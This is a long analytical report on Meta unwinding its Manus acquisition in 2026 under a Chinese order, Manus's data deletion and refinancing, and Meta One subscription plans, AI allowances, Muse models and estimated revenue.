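In July Meta announced that it would soon charge for some advanced AI features, according to Social Media Today. The May tests had only let people in three countries pay for a larger AI allowance. Meta set out the plans and their AI limits when it launched Meta One in September.

In August Meta told Meta One subscribers about more benefits for creators and businesses. Jonah Manzano, a social media researcher, posted screenshots of the notices on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. The notices listed a bigger follow button on Reels for professional Facebook profiles, automatic invitations to follow an account, space for up to three business locations on a profile, and more use of Meta's AI tools for answering customers in Messenger.

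Meta had already listed the follow button and the automatic invitations when it described Advanced in May, so the August notices may partly have been announcements that expected features had arrived. Meta promoted the invitations as a way to "grow followers automatically". Social Media Today pointed out that Facebook had offered such invitations for some time, and that there was little data on whether they worked.

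## How Manus was separated from Meta, June to October 2026

While Meta was launching its first subscriptions, it also had to give Manus back. It had completed the purchase in December 2025, so the two sides couldn't just keep what they had, as they could have if the deal had fallen through before closing. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) compared undoing the purchase to having to "unscramble the eggs".

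To separate the two companies, somebody has to take Meta's shares in Manus, and Meta has to get its money back. Employees who joined Meta have to decide whether to stay or leave. Each company has to stop using the other's data, and engineers have to remove any code one company has built into the other's systems. Knowledge is the hardest thing to return, because a Meta engineer who had spent three months learning how Manus manages an agent's memory would still know it afterwards.

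According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*, China gave the companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks to separate, and they had to restore Manus' Chinese assets to their original state. That could mean their state before the sale to Meta or before the move to Singapore. The separation took about four months.

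### The data barrier and what Meta may have kept

At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its employees from using Manus for internal projects. In an internal memo, Meta told employees to move existing projects to Meta's own systems and not to start new ones on Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The memo called this "sunsetting" Manus, or phasing it out. The change applied only inside Meta, and Manus stayed open to its own customers.

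Meta's staff had evidently been using Manus for their own work, so some of them now had to rebuild that work with other tools. The Ads Manager link and the connectors that Meta's customers used were probably easier to undo, because Manus still ran as a separate service behind them. Meta would have had much more to take apart if it had put the agent inside Instagram or Meta AI.

Neither company has disclosed whether Meta kept a right to use any of Manus' code, or whether any Manus employees stayed at Meta. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported in early September that the original founding team was running Manus again. But the two companies had worked together for five months before the data barrier went up, and Meta then stepped up work on its own agent. Some of what Meta learned from Manus may well have helped with that work, although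 there is no public evidence of this.

### Who bought Manus back

On June 11, Stan reported that Manus' founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back from Meta. A week later, *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Manus' original investors planned to pay $2 billion. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026), citing the news site The Information, named the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund among those investors. Stan's and Mullick's reports could both be right if the founders' $1 billion was part of the $2 billion.

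In July the *Financial Times* reported that, under the plan, the investors would buy Manus at the $2 billion valuation Meta had agreed to, and Tencent would become the largest shareholder but own less than half (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*). New investors could join, and some former ones were expected to stay out.

In the simplest kind of reversal, the original owners return the money and get their shares back. For example, a fund that had sold a 10% stake for $200 million would pay Meta $200 million to get it back. If another fund preferred to keep its cash, somebody else would have to buy the shares it had sold, so the ownership would differ slightly from before.

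The price was attractive to the buyers because Manus had grown so much. The Information reported in June that Manus's revenue run rate had reached about $500 million, four times the $125 million the company had reported in December. At $2 billion, the investors would be paying four times the run rate, whereas Meta had paid at least sixteen times. Meta was selling under a government order, so it was in a poor position to wait for a better offer.

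Neither Meta nor Manus has published the terms of the repayment. It's not known whether the buyers paid the full $2 billion, when they paid it, or what happened to the $500 million that Meta had reportedly set aside to keep Manus' employees.

### What Meta's accounts show

Meta may not have paid the full price by the time China issued its order. At the end of March 2026, it owed $2.17 billion for businesses and intangible assets it had acquired, up from $159 million a year earlier. That is close to the reported price of Manus, but the figure covers all of Meta's acquisitions, so the match could be a coincidence. If most of the debt was for Manus, undoing the deal would have meant cancelling that debt as well as returning cash.

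The order came in April, so any early loss would have appeared in the second quarter. Verdict reported that Meta's costs that quarter included $2.4 billion for legal proceedings and $1.18 billion in severance pay, but didn't mention a charge for Manus. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $18.8 billion for the quarter, so writing off the whole $2 billion would have reduced it by about a tenth. Meta would probably have pointed out a loss of that size, which suggests it expected to recover most of the money.

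Manus became independent in late August, so any gain or loss on the sale itself would fall in Meta's third quarter. If the investors paid roughly what Meta had paid, the gain or loss could be too small for Meta to report separately.

### The notice of August 11

On August 11, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be an independent company again and would delete the data that "certain users" had generated since Meta acquired the company on December 29, 2025. These users had until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on August 23 to save their work, and could restore it from August 25. Other users could continue as usual.

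Manus sent the affected users notices in the app and by email. It didn't give their number or say where they lived. What they lost depended mostly on when they had joined and subscribed, as Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) explained:

| Affected customer | Account | Paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Joined and subscribed before December 29 | Kept | Kept, with a free month's worth of extra credits |
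| Joined before December 29 but subscribed later | Kept | Cancelled, with a partial refund |
| Joined on or after December 29, or changed their email address or other user information since then | Deleted | Cancelled, with a partial refund |

In all three groups, Manus deleted every task that the customer had created or updated since December 29. If someone had started a market study in November and added a chart in January, the whole study would be deleted. A customer who had used Manus since its launch but changed email addresses in February would lose the entire account, including work from before Meta was involved.

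### What a paying customer had to do

For example, if a designer had joined Manus in March 2026 and paid $40 on the first of each month, Manus would have cancelled her subscription on August 11 and refunded the unused part of the month, about $27 if it counted by the day. She would have come out ahead financially, because Manus also gave subscribers a new month's credits and free use of the same plan until the deletion began, according to the refund page of the *Service Change Overview*.

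Saving her work took more effort. The *Service Change Overview* page on backups told customers like her to download two files, a small one that proved their identity and a larger one that held their tasks. The larger file could be tens of gigabytes, and Manus split it into packages of up to 4 gigabytes. If she did more work after the backup, she had to make another.

She then couldn't use Manus for two days. From 8 a.m. Singapore time on August 25, she could restore her account, log in and upload her tasks. She could restore it only once, so she had to make sure the backup contained everything she needed. She also had to switch each connector back on by hand, and her old subscription was gone.

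Any website a user had built with Manus went offline on August 23 and stayed offline until the user restored their data, according to the restoration page of the *Service Change Overview*. A bakery that took orders through such a site would have lost at least two days of orders, or two weeks of them if the owner was away on holiday for that long.

On a team plan, only the team's owner could back up and restore the team's work. Other members could export a readable copy of their own tasks but couldn't load it back into Manus. If the owner's personal account was one of those due for deletion, Manus deleted the entire team account, even if other members had joined much earlier.

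Manus was also ending Facebook login, so anyone who used only that had to add another login method before making a backup. Manus didn't have email addresses for people who had registered with Facebook or an Apple ID, and could only reach them through the app. If one of these users didn't open it during those twelve days, they could have lost months of work without knowing about the deadline.

### Why Manus deleted the data

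Manus said that it was complying with "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" and that there had been no security breach. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) pointed out that the company did not name the jurisdictions or the requirements.

Two days after the deletion, Manus let customers upload the same data again. This would have defeated the purpose if a regulator had objected to Manus holding the data at all. China may have demanded the deletion as part of returning Manus to its earlier state, but that doesn't explain why Manus allowed the new uploads.

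It makes more sense if the problem was the transfer between owners. Manus had collected the data while it belonged to Meta, and a privacy or security rule might have prevented Meta from passing the data to a company with new owners. Customers who downloaded their work and uploaded it themselves would be giving it to the new company directly. This would also explain why Manus deleted the accounts of people who had only changed their email address, because it had collected the new address under Meta's ownership.

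Manus hasn't confirmed this inference. The company gave its deadlines in American and Central European time as well as Singapore time, which may indicate where the affected customers lived, but it had many customers in those places anyway.

### The October funding round

On October 8 Butterfly Effect, Manus' parent company, announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reported that the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital co-led the round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. AsiaOne called them "existing investors", so they probably did buy back into Manus over the summer, although this doesn't confirm the price they paid.

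Bloomberg had reported in September that the round was expected to value Manus at $4 billion. Deutscher (2026) noted in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* that this was about double what Meta had reportedly paid. Meta missed out on this gain, which would make a $100 million investment in the buyback at the reported price worth between $175 million and $200 million, depending on whether the $4 billion includes the new money.

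The new valuation was lower relative to revenue, though, than the one Meta had accepted. Manus' reported run rate had quadrupled since December while its valuation had only doubled, so investors were paying about eight times the run rate instead of sixteen. Perhaps they thought the growth wouldn't last, or that China's order had reduced the number of companies that could buy Manus. The $500 million run rate dates from June, before the cancellations and deletions in August, and doesn't measure profit.

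Manus had released version 2.0 of its agent a few days before the announcement. Deutscher reported that it came with a new harness, the software around the language models, which Manus said used 23.2% fewer tokens on some tasks and worked more than 28% faster. Using fewer tokens would make a considerable difference to Manus' profits. Another new feature, Cue, let users give an agent its own email account and digital wallet.

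Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's promise to remove all Chinese owners from Manus. Ten months later, Tencent was again one of its backers, and the American firm Benchmark, which had led the 2025 round, was not among the investors that AsiaOne named. The change in investors may please Beijing, but Chinese owners could revive the worries about American models and customers that had helped drive Manus to Singapore.

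The Information reported in June that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong stock listing. That would also suit Chinese regulators, who have been discouraging offshore parent companies like the one Manus used. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus wouldn't begin the listing process until at least 2027.

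## Meta One in September 2026, with Meta's own AI in place of Manus

On September 15, 2026, about three weeks after Manus became independent again, Meta launched Meta One as the brand for all its new subscriptions. Meta One included the four plans Meta had tested since May and two more expensive ones for creators and businesses. The AI features ran on Muse, a family of models Meta had trained itself.

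Hutchinson (2026) wrote about the two AI plans on August 26 in *Meta adds new AI subscription packages*. By the launch, Meta had renamed the cheaper one from Meta One Plus to Core.

Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reported that the plans together offered more than 50 features. Bell's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026) reported prices from $2.99 to $499 a month.

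| Plan | Monthly price | Meant for | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Users of one app | Extras for WhatsApp |
| Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus | $3.99 each | Users of one app | Extras for that app |
| Core | $7.99 | Individuals | The three Plus plans and more AI use |
| Premium | $19.99 | Individuals who use AI heavily | Core with a larger AI allowance |
| Essential | From $14.99 | Creators and businesses | Verified badge, protection from impersonation, the three Plus plans and more AI use |
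| Advanced | From $49.99 | Creators and businesses | Essential plus links in posts, more analytics and some human support |
| Expert | From $149 | Creators and businesses | Advanced with higher limits |
| Max | From $499 | Creators and businesses | The highest limits, unlimited human support and calls with an adviser |

Not everyone could buy these plans straight away. In early December, Meta's help pages for Core and Premium still had a notice describing Meta One as "in limited testing", and the Premium page also described it as "becoming available globally". Both descriptions are probably true in a sense, since Meta tends to release features country by country, but they wouldn't much help someone who couldn't find the plan in the app.

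### What the bundle saves

Core costs $7.99 a month, and the three Plus plans cost $10.97 separately, so someone who wants all three saves $2.98 a month, or 27%, with Core. For anyone else, Core is more like an AI subscription with some extras, and the effective price of the AI depends on which Plus plans they would have bought anyway.

| Plus plans the person would buy anyway | Cost separately | Extra cost of Core |
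|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7.99 |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | $5.00 |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | $4.00 |
| Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus | $6.98 | $1.01 |
| Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus | $7.98 | $0.01 |
| All three | $10.97 | −$2.98 |

The discount makes sense for Meta if most Core subscribers would otherwise have bought one Plus plan or none. Someone who moves from Instagram Plus to Core pays Meta $4.00 more a month, while someone who moves from all three Plus plans pays $2.98 less. If all Core subscribers came from these two groups, Meta would take in more money as long as fewer than 57% had moved from all three plans. Meta would also have to pay for the AI they used, so the actual threshold is lower.

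Premium is a simpler purchase. It costs $12 more than Core, and all that the extra money buys is a larger AI allowance.

Core and Premium are only for personal accounts. Bundles for an Instagram business account start at $14.99, for Essential. Core subscribers also have to be adults, which excludes many people who might enjoy the animated hearts and custom icons.

### The plans for creators and businesses

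Essential improved after the May tests. It now includes the three Plus plans, which would cost $10.97 on their own, so the badge and everything else add only $4.02. The more expensive plans mostly raise limits, as Meta set out in its list of benefits in late November:

| Benefit | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with a human agent | None listed | 1 a month | 5 a month | Unlimited |
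| Instagram posts with links | None listed | 4 a month | 8 a month | 12 a month |
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Credits for WhatsApp broadcasts | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Cloud storage for video projects | 3 TB | 6 TB | 15 TB | 30 TB |

Buying a higher plan doesn't make these benefits much cheaper. Advanced and Max both give about 10 broadcast credits per dollar, and Expert gives about 8. A shop that only wanted more links would pay an extra $99 a month to go from Advanced to Expert, for four more Instagram posts and four more reels with links. Max costs ten times as much as Advanced for three times as many linked posts, so its other benefits would have to justify the price. A company with 20 people handling its Instagram account might need the shared access. Max also includes a call with an adviser every six months, or two calls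 in a year's subscription, which costs $5,988.

The prices closely follow those of Meta Verified, the older paid badge. Meta advertises Meta Verified's features as "now available in Meta One", but still lists four Meta Verified plans for creators at $14.99, $49.99, $149.99 and $499. At the lowest price, Essential looks like the better deal, but Meta still lists no human support under it. Creators who bought the badge mainly to protect against losing an account may want to check this before switching.

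The plan names are confusing. Meta Verified's four plans are called Standard, Plus, Premium and Max, so "Premium" can mean a $19.99 AI plan or a $149.99 badge plan. Siegler made fun of the names in May in *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*.

Meta doesn't allow governments, political organisations or politicians to use the paid benefits. It gives no reason in its list, but several of the benefits help an account reach more people, and Meta would have had trouble defending selling that extra reach to a candidate for $49.99.

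### How the AI allowance works

Everyone can use Meta's AI for free up to a limit, which a subscription raises. Meta explained the system on a help page written during the tests, when Core was still called Plus. The allowance covered making and editing images and videos with Meta's more advanced models, as well as using "Thinking mode", in which the model spends longer working through a problem before answering. Thinking mode was available only in the Meta AI app and on its website.

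A free user who reaches the limit can wait until the next day or subscribe. A subscriber gets one allowance for each billing cycle, normally a month, and any unused part expires when the cycle ends.

Paying mainly helps people who use AI in bursts. Say a free user can make 10 images a day and a subscriber can make 200 a month (both figures are invented). The free user could make more images in a month, 300, but only by making 10 every day. A parent who needs 40 versions of a poster the evening before a school fair would run out after 10, while a subscriber could make all 40.

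The drawback is that a subscriber can use up a month's allowance in a weekend. On its help page, Meta told subscribers who run out to wait for the next billing cycle, which could be four weeks away. It didn't mention an option to buy more, which Manus customers have, or say whether these subscribers can still use the free daily allowance. They presumably can, because otherwise they would have less access for the rest of the month than non-subscribers.

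One allowance covers all the profiles a person has linked in Accounts Center, Meta's system for managing several accounts together. If someone makes 30 images on Instagram, they have less left for Facebook and Meta AI. Subscribers can't give away or sell any unused allowance, but if they cancel, they can use the rest until the billing cycle ends.

A monthly cap limits how much Meta spends on very heavy users. Manus instead sells these users extra credits, so it can earn more from them. When a Core subscriber reaches the cap, Meta can only offer an upgrade to Premium, its largest plan for individuals.

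Thinking mode may no longer be part of what subscribers pay for. In late November, Meta described Premium as including a larger allowance for AI features "such as" image and video generation, and left out Thinking mode. Meta may only have shortened its list of examples, but it does not currently promise subscribers longer reasoning.

### Limits that Meta won't publish

Meta still doesn't disclose how large the allowances are. It told TechCrunch that they could vary by "country, surface and system conditions", according to Ammon News' *Meta expands subscription push with new AI-focused plans* (2026), a republished TechCrunch story. A "surface" is where someone uses the feature, such as Instagram or the Meta AI app. "System conditions" probably means how busy Meta's computers are.

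The explanation is believable, because Meta had been short of computing capacity all year, and a fixed promise of 100 videos a month would be expensive to keep if millions of people made their videos on New Year's Eve. But Meta could have published a minimum and let people make more when capacity allowed.

Without a number, a buyer can't work out the price per video or tell whether Premium is good value. If Core allowed 20 videos a month and Premium 100 (invented figures again), the extra 80 would cost 15 cents each. If Premium allowed only 40, the extra 20 would cost 60 cents each. Meta could also reduce the allowance without changing the price, and subscribers would have trouble proving it.

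Meta One subscribers make one image or one short video at a time, so each request takes a more predictable amount of work than a Manus task, but they don't know how many requests their plan covers. The practical way to find out is to subscribe to Core for a month and see whether the allowance runs out.

### Whether Vibes has a limit now

In January, Meta proposed charging people who made more than a certain number of videos in Vibes, its AI video feed. Meta One works on the same principle, but Meta doesn't mention Vibes in its list of plan benefits or its explanation of the allowance.

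The allowance may well cover Vibes anyway. Meta applies it to its advanced video models "across eligible Meta technologies", and it named the Meta AI app, where Vibes began, as one of these. If Vibes is covered, a video made for it with one of these models would count toward the allowance like any other. Meta hasn't confirmed this, and it might exempt Vibes to keep the feed full of new clips. Meta doesn't list watching clips among the uses it limits.

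It makes sense that Meta ended up with one allowance for all its apps, because if only Vibes had a limit, people could have made the same video elsewhere in Meta AI and then posted it.

### The Muse models

Muse comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta set up in June 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Its head, Alexandr Wang, came from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. He joined when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, about seven times the reported price of Manus.

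The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. This language model now powers the Meta AI assistant. It placed in the top five on benchmarks run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, a big improvement on Meta's position a year earlier. By early August, Meta had also released Muse Image and Muse Video, which make pictures and clips. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that people can download and run on their own computers.

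Meta One subscribers mostly pay for the image and video models. Ammon News reported that they could use Muse Image and Muse Video more often, along with voice effects and Restyle, a tool that changes the look of an Instagram Story. If someone asks Restyle to make a clip of a birthday cake look like a watercolour, Meta has to run a model on that clip, whereas an ordinary filter can run on the phone.

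Having its own Muse models changed what Meta could afford to sell, because it doesn't have to pay another AI company for each request. When Meta introduced Vibes in September 2025, it relied partly on the outside companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Manus had run on Anthropic's Claude.

Muse Spark came out 19 days before China ordered Meta to give up Manus. By then Meta no longer depended on another company for a capable language model, although it still lacked an agent as widely used as Manus.

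### The Muse agent, and what replaced Manus

Meta Superintelligence Labs also makes an AI agent with the same name, Muse. Meta doesn't include the agent in any of the Meta One plans it describes, from Core to Max, or list it among the uses that count towards the allowance. In May, Meta's head of subscriptions hoped to sell access to agents alongside these plans, but Meta's list for individuals still has no general-purpose agent.

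Meta One has no direct replacement for Manus as a paid product. The cheapest current Manus plan costs $20 and includes 4,000 credits, enough for 20 tasks like the basketball chart described earlier, or four small web apps. Premium costs $19.99 and includes a larger but unstated number of images and videos, plus the extras for three social apps. Manus would be the better choice for a market study or a working website, but of little use for decorating Instagram Stories.

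The creator and business plans offer something closer to an agent. They include more use of Meta Business Agent, which automatically answers customers' messages at any hour. If a customer asks a florist on WhatsApp at midnight whether she delivers on Sundays, Business Agent can reply. With Manus, the florist would have had to pass on the question herself, but Manus could also do longer related tasks, such as researching competitors' prices and turning them into slides.

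In its launch post, quoted by Reuters, Meta promised more "features and agent skills" for small businesses and creators, covering marketing, daily operations and content. This is much of what Meta had wanted Manus to do for its advertisers. Meta gave no date, and its late November list didn't yet include a skill for running a whole marketing campaign.

There is still no public evidence that Muse uses code or methods from Manus. Meta owned Manus while developing Muse, but that doesn't prove it used Manus's work, because Meta had thousands of AI staff of its own and many companies were building agents at the time.

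### Compared with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Premium costs the same as other companies' standard AI plans. *Meta Enters Consumer AI Race With Paid Meta One Subscriptions*, written during the tests, reported that Premium's price matched those of OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro, which includes the Gemini assistant. Anthropic's Claude Pro cost $20 a month in 2025.

The same article also described Meta's $7.99 plan as less than half the price of its competitors' plans. That is true only of their $20 plans. Meta's price again roughly matched those of cheaper plans that OpenAI and Google had brought to the United States in January 2026, ChatGPT Go at $8 and Google AI Plus at $7.99.

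The Decoder's *Meta One* describes a similarity in more than price. Meta planned to charge for more computing, longer reasoning and more images and video, as OpenAI and Google do. If Meta has since stopped selling longer reasoning, the plans are now less alike. People also pay for ChatGPT or Claude to write reports, analyse spreadsheets and program. Meta AI can help with some of this, but Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium emphasise pictures and videos.

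OpenAI also gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers an agent in July 2025, limited to 40 requests a month. Meta's Premium subscribers in late 2026 pay about the same but get no agent and no published limit.

Meta doesn't sell individuals a plan as expensive as its competitors' top plans. Siegler noted in May that Google had just added a $100 version of its AI Ultra plan. Meta's plans above $20 are all for creators and businesses, and much of their price covers support, storage and reach. Perhaps Meta doubts that enough people depend on its AI to pay $100 for it.

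Few people may be willing to pay even $20. According to EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*, nine in ten American internet users had heard of Meta AI, but only 28.3% had tried it, even though Meta had built it into apps they already used. Most people who knew about the assistant had therefore never used it, let alone reached its free limit.

Meta's advantage is that it can bundle AI with features OpenAI can't offer, such as putting a subscriber's Story at the front of the row on Instagram. Google similarly bundles Gemini with cloud storage, which many people need anyway. For someone who already pays for Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus, Meta's AI is almost free, so it doesn't have to be better than ChatGPT. Meta would have a much harder time persuading someone to cancel ChatGPT Plus and take Premium instead.

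### Subscribers' data and adverts

Meta doesn't list removing adverts among the features of Core or Premium, so subscribers will probably still see them. Meta says on its Core page that its own privacy policy covers information about the subscription, such as the renewal date and payment details, even for someone who buys only WhatsApp Plus. WhatsApp's separate policy covers how that person uses WhatsApp, including the paid features.

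So when someone pays for a few ringtones, Meta gets a billing record it can handle under its own, broader policy, but it doesn't get the contents of that person's WhatsApp chats with friends, which WhatsApp encrypts.

Linking accounts probably matters more. Meta advises Premium subscribers to put all their profiles in the same Accounts Center so that the benefits work on all of them. Some people deliberately keep a professional Facebook profile separate from a private Instagram account. To use one subscription on both, they would have to tell Meta that both belong to them. The EU's Digital Markets Act limits what Meta can do with that link, but most other countries have no such rule.

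Meta announced in October 2025 that, from that December, it would use people's conversations with the assistant to choose adverts and posts, except in a few places including the EU and Britain. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots may then see adverts for boots. Core and Premium don't include an exemption, so a subscriber who uses the assistant more may be paying Meta while also giving it more data to sell adverts with.

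This is a weakness against a competitor whose paid plans have no adverts, at least for people who discuss their health or finances with an AI.

### The reaction

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One in a post soon after the launch and drew a backlash from social media users (Combs, 2026, *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri*). In the headline of TechRadar's *Meta wants you to pay for more AI*, one person proposed that Meta pay them instead and give them no AI.

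Angry replies are a poor measure of demand, since people who are content with the free app rarely comment, and those who want the extras can buy them. Meta had also said that subscriptions and free trials together had reached 15 million. But as the joke suggests, some people dislike having an AI assistant in their messages and search bar, and no Meta One plan lets them remove it.

Meta generally answers complaints about charging by saying that the main functions of its apps and basic use of Meta AI will stay free. This addresses people's fear of having to pay for what they already have, but not objections to the AI itself. "Basic" is also as flexible a word as "core" was in January. Meta sets the free daily limit and doesn't publish it, so it could lower the limit to sell more subscriptions and still keep its promise.

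### Additions up to December

At the launch, Meta said it would soon extend Meta One to its AI glasses and to Edits, its video-editing app. Edits would get a separate plan, Edits Plus, with cloud storage for video projects and more use of the app's AI assistant.

By late November the creator and business plans included the storage, from 3 terabytes in Essential to 30 in Max. Even 3 terabytes is a lot for an app that makes short videos. A creator can start a project on an iPhone and finish it on an iPad, but Meta's examples only cover moving between Apple devices or between Android devices, so someone with an iPhone and an Android tablet may not be able to move a project between them. Meta did not list storage as a benefit of Core or Premium, and had not yet listed anything for the glasses in any plan.

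## What the subscriptions earn, and what Meta spends on AI

The day after Meta announced its subscription tests in January 2026, the research firm Forrester (2026) started an overnight poll of 455 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp at least once a week. About 15% said they would "definitely" or "probably" subscribe, and 70% said they definitely or probably wouldn't.

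Forrester also listed eight possible features and asked people to pick up to three they would value most. Almost half (47%) picked none. The table compares the other answers with what Meta was selling by the autumn.

| Feature | Share who picked it | What Meta sold by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience and privacy controls | 27% | Some, in Instagram Plus |
| Viewing Stories anonymously | 19% | Instagram Plus |
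| More AI creation tools | 19% | Core and Premium |
| Priority access to new features and support | 18% | Human support, in Advanced and above |
| Advanced analytics | 15% | A little in Instagram Plus, more in Advanced |
| Help from an AI agent with workflows | 10% | Only Business Agent, for businesses |
| Seeing which followers don't follow back | 9% | Nothing |
| Unlimited audience lists | 8% | Instagram Plus |

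27% picked audience control, but only 8% picked an unlimited audience list, which is one form of it. People may like the idea of more privacy better than any particular tool for it. The agent, the option closest to Manus, may have been less popular because of its description, since few people think of planning a holiday as a workflow.

Of those who expected to subscribe, 39% would pay no more than $3.99 a month and another 26% would pay between $4 and $7.99. That leaves about 5% of the whole sample, or two dozen people, who would pay $8 or more, while Meta's Premium plan costs $19.99.

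The poll is weak evidence about Meta's users as a whole. Forrester drew the sample from its own online community and didn't weight it to match any country's population. All three countries are rich, and no respondent had seen the plans or their prices. Forrester also noted that people who say they will subscribe often don't, but argued that even 5% of Meta's users could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Five percent of 3.6 billion people is 180 million, and at $3.99 each they would pay $718 million a month.

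### 15 million subscriptions and trials

Meta's only public figure is much lower than Forrester's 5%. When Meta One launched in September, Reuters reported 15 million subscriptions and trials, equal to about 0.4% of the people who use Meta's apps daily. If all 15 million paid $3.99 a month, Meta would collect $718 million in a year, as much as Forrester's 5% would pay in a month.

The number of paying customers must be lower than 15 million, because the total includes free trials. Meta may also count someone who bought Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus separately as two subscriptions. It hasn't published how many people are on each plan.

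In Meta's favour, the Plus plans had been on sale worldwide for less than four months, while Snapchat+ took more than three years to reach about 3.5% of Snapchat's daily users. But Meta can advertise a new plan to billions of people inside its own apps, so it had less excuse than most companies for a slow start.

### The line in the accounts that includes subscriptions

Meta's "other revenue", a small non-advertising line, grew quickly in 2026. It was $885 million in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat, and passed $1 billion for the first time in the second. AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026) gives $1.1 billion for the third.

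| Quarter of 2026 | Other revenue | A year earlier | Increase | Growth | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $885m | $510m | $375m | 74% | 1.6% |
| Second | $1,010m | $580m | $430m | 73% | 1.7% |
| Third | $1,100m | $690m | $410m | 59% | 1.7% |

(Figures are rounded, and the one for the second quarter comes from applying the 73% growth rate to the year before.)

The line brought in about $3 billion in nine months, more than in all of 2025. The timing of its growth doesn't match the launch of the new subscriptions. Revenue grew 74% in the first quarter, but Instagram only began its first test on about March 30, so the new plans contributed almost nothing to that growth. Growth slowed in the third quarter, the first in which the Plus plans were on sale throughout.

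In both the first and third quarters, Meta named paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions as the two main causes, but did not say how much money came from each. An airline that sends boarding passes on WhatsApp therefore adds to the same revenue line as a teacher who buys Instagram Plus or a shop that has paid for Meta Verified since 2023.

Manus may also have added to Meta's other revenue. Meta owned it from late December to late August, while its reported revenue run rate rose from $125 million to about $500 million. If Manus's sales grew steadily and Meta counted them as other revenue, they added about $50 million in the first quarter and $100 million in the second. Losing those sales in late August would then explain a little of the slowdown. Meta doesn't mention Manus in its explanations, though "subscriptions" could include it.

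The accounts give a rough ceiling on revenue from the new plans. WhatsApp messaging was bringing in about $500 million a quarter at the end of 2025. If it hadn't grown since, everything else in the line would have come to $600 million in the third quarter of 2026. If it had grown by 40%, the rest would have come to $400 million. In either case, the new plans would be only part of the remainder.

### An estimate from the app stores

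An outside firm's estimate from September comes closer to measuring what the new plans earn. The firm calculated that in the week of September 9, Instagram took in an average of $1.2 million a day through Apple's and Google's app stores, and Facebook took in $528,000.

Reports disagree about which firm the figures came from. Rojas (2026), in *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent*, credits the same figures to both Appfigures and Apptopia. Сизов's *Meta розширює можливості підписки з орієнтацією на штучний інтелект* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, credits Appfigures but links to a page on Apptopia's website about record subscription revenue. Apptopia is almost certainly the source.

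The two reports also give different baselines for the increases. Сизов wrote that the figures were up 475% for Instagram and 143% for Facebook from the previous week. According to Rojas, Apptopia compared them with the average for the previous eight weeks, which was $209,000 a day for Instagram. A 143% increase would put Facebook's earlier average at about $217,000 a day.

Apptopia's figures cover in-app purchases, which people make inside the phone app and pay for through the app store. They should include Meta Verified when bought that way, as well as smaller items such as tips for creators. They leave out web purchases, which businesses in particular may prefer, and the estimates for these two apps don't cover WhatsApp Plus.

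Subtracting the earlier average removes most of the income from older products. Instagram's income rose by $991,000 a day and Facebook's by $311,000, and Rojas projected the combined $1.3 million a day over a year to get $475 million. This may slightly understate income from the new plans, because Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus were already on sale during the eight earlier weeks.

Neither report says whether the estimate includes the stores' share. The two apps' total income implies roughly $630 million a year. If that includes the stores' share, and they keep 30%, Meta would receive about $440 million. If Apptopia had already deducted a 30% fee, users would be paying about $900 million.

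Rojas attributes the jump to Meta One, while Сизов attributes it to the Plus plans. The week of September 9 began six days before Meta One's official launch, but some people could already buy the bundles during the phased rollout, so both may have contributed.

### Why one week may be misleading

Subscribers pay once a month, so a week of high payments may not be typical. If Instagram offered a million people a free month on August 10, those who kept the plan would first pay around September 10. Instagram's subscription income would jump, then fall back until the next payments came due in October.

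If that happened, multiplying the week's income by 52 would count each monthly payment about four times. In an extreme case, Instagram and Facebook would take $1.73 million a day for one week a month and their earlier level of about $430,000 a day for the rest. That would come to about $265 million a year instead of $630 million. There is no public evidence that a batch of trials ended that week, but Meta did offer trials and counted them in its 15 million.

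The estimate could also be too low for late 2026, because it mostly predates the full launch of Meta One. If the higher income lasted from September 9 to the end of the month, it added less than $30 million to Meta's third quarter. The fourth quarter will be the first with three full months of Meta One.

### How many subscribers the estimate implies

Instagram takes in $1.2 million a day, or about $36.5 million a month. If all of that came from people paying $3.99 for Instagram Plus, the plan would have about 9.1 million subscribers. The same calculation gives 4 million subscribers for Facebook Plus, for a total of about 13 million.

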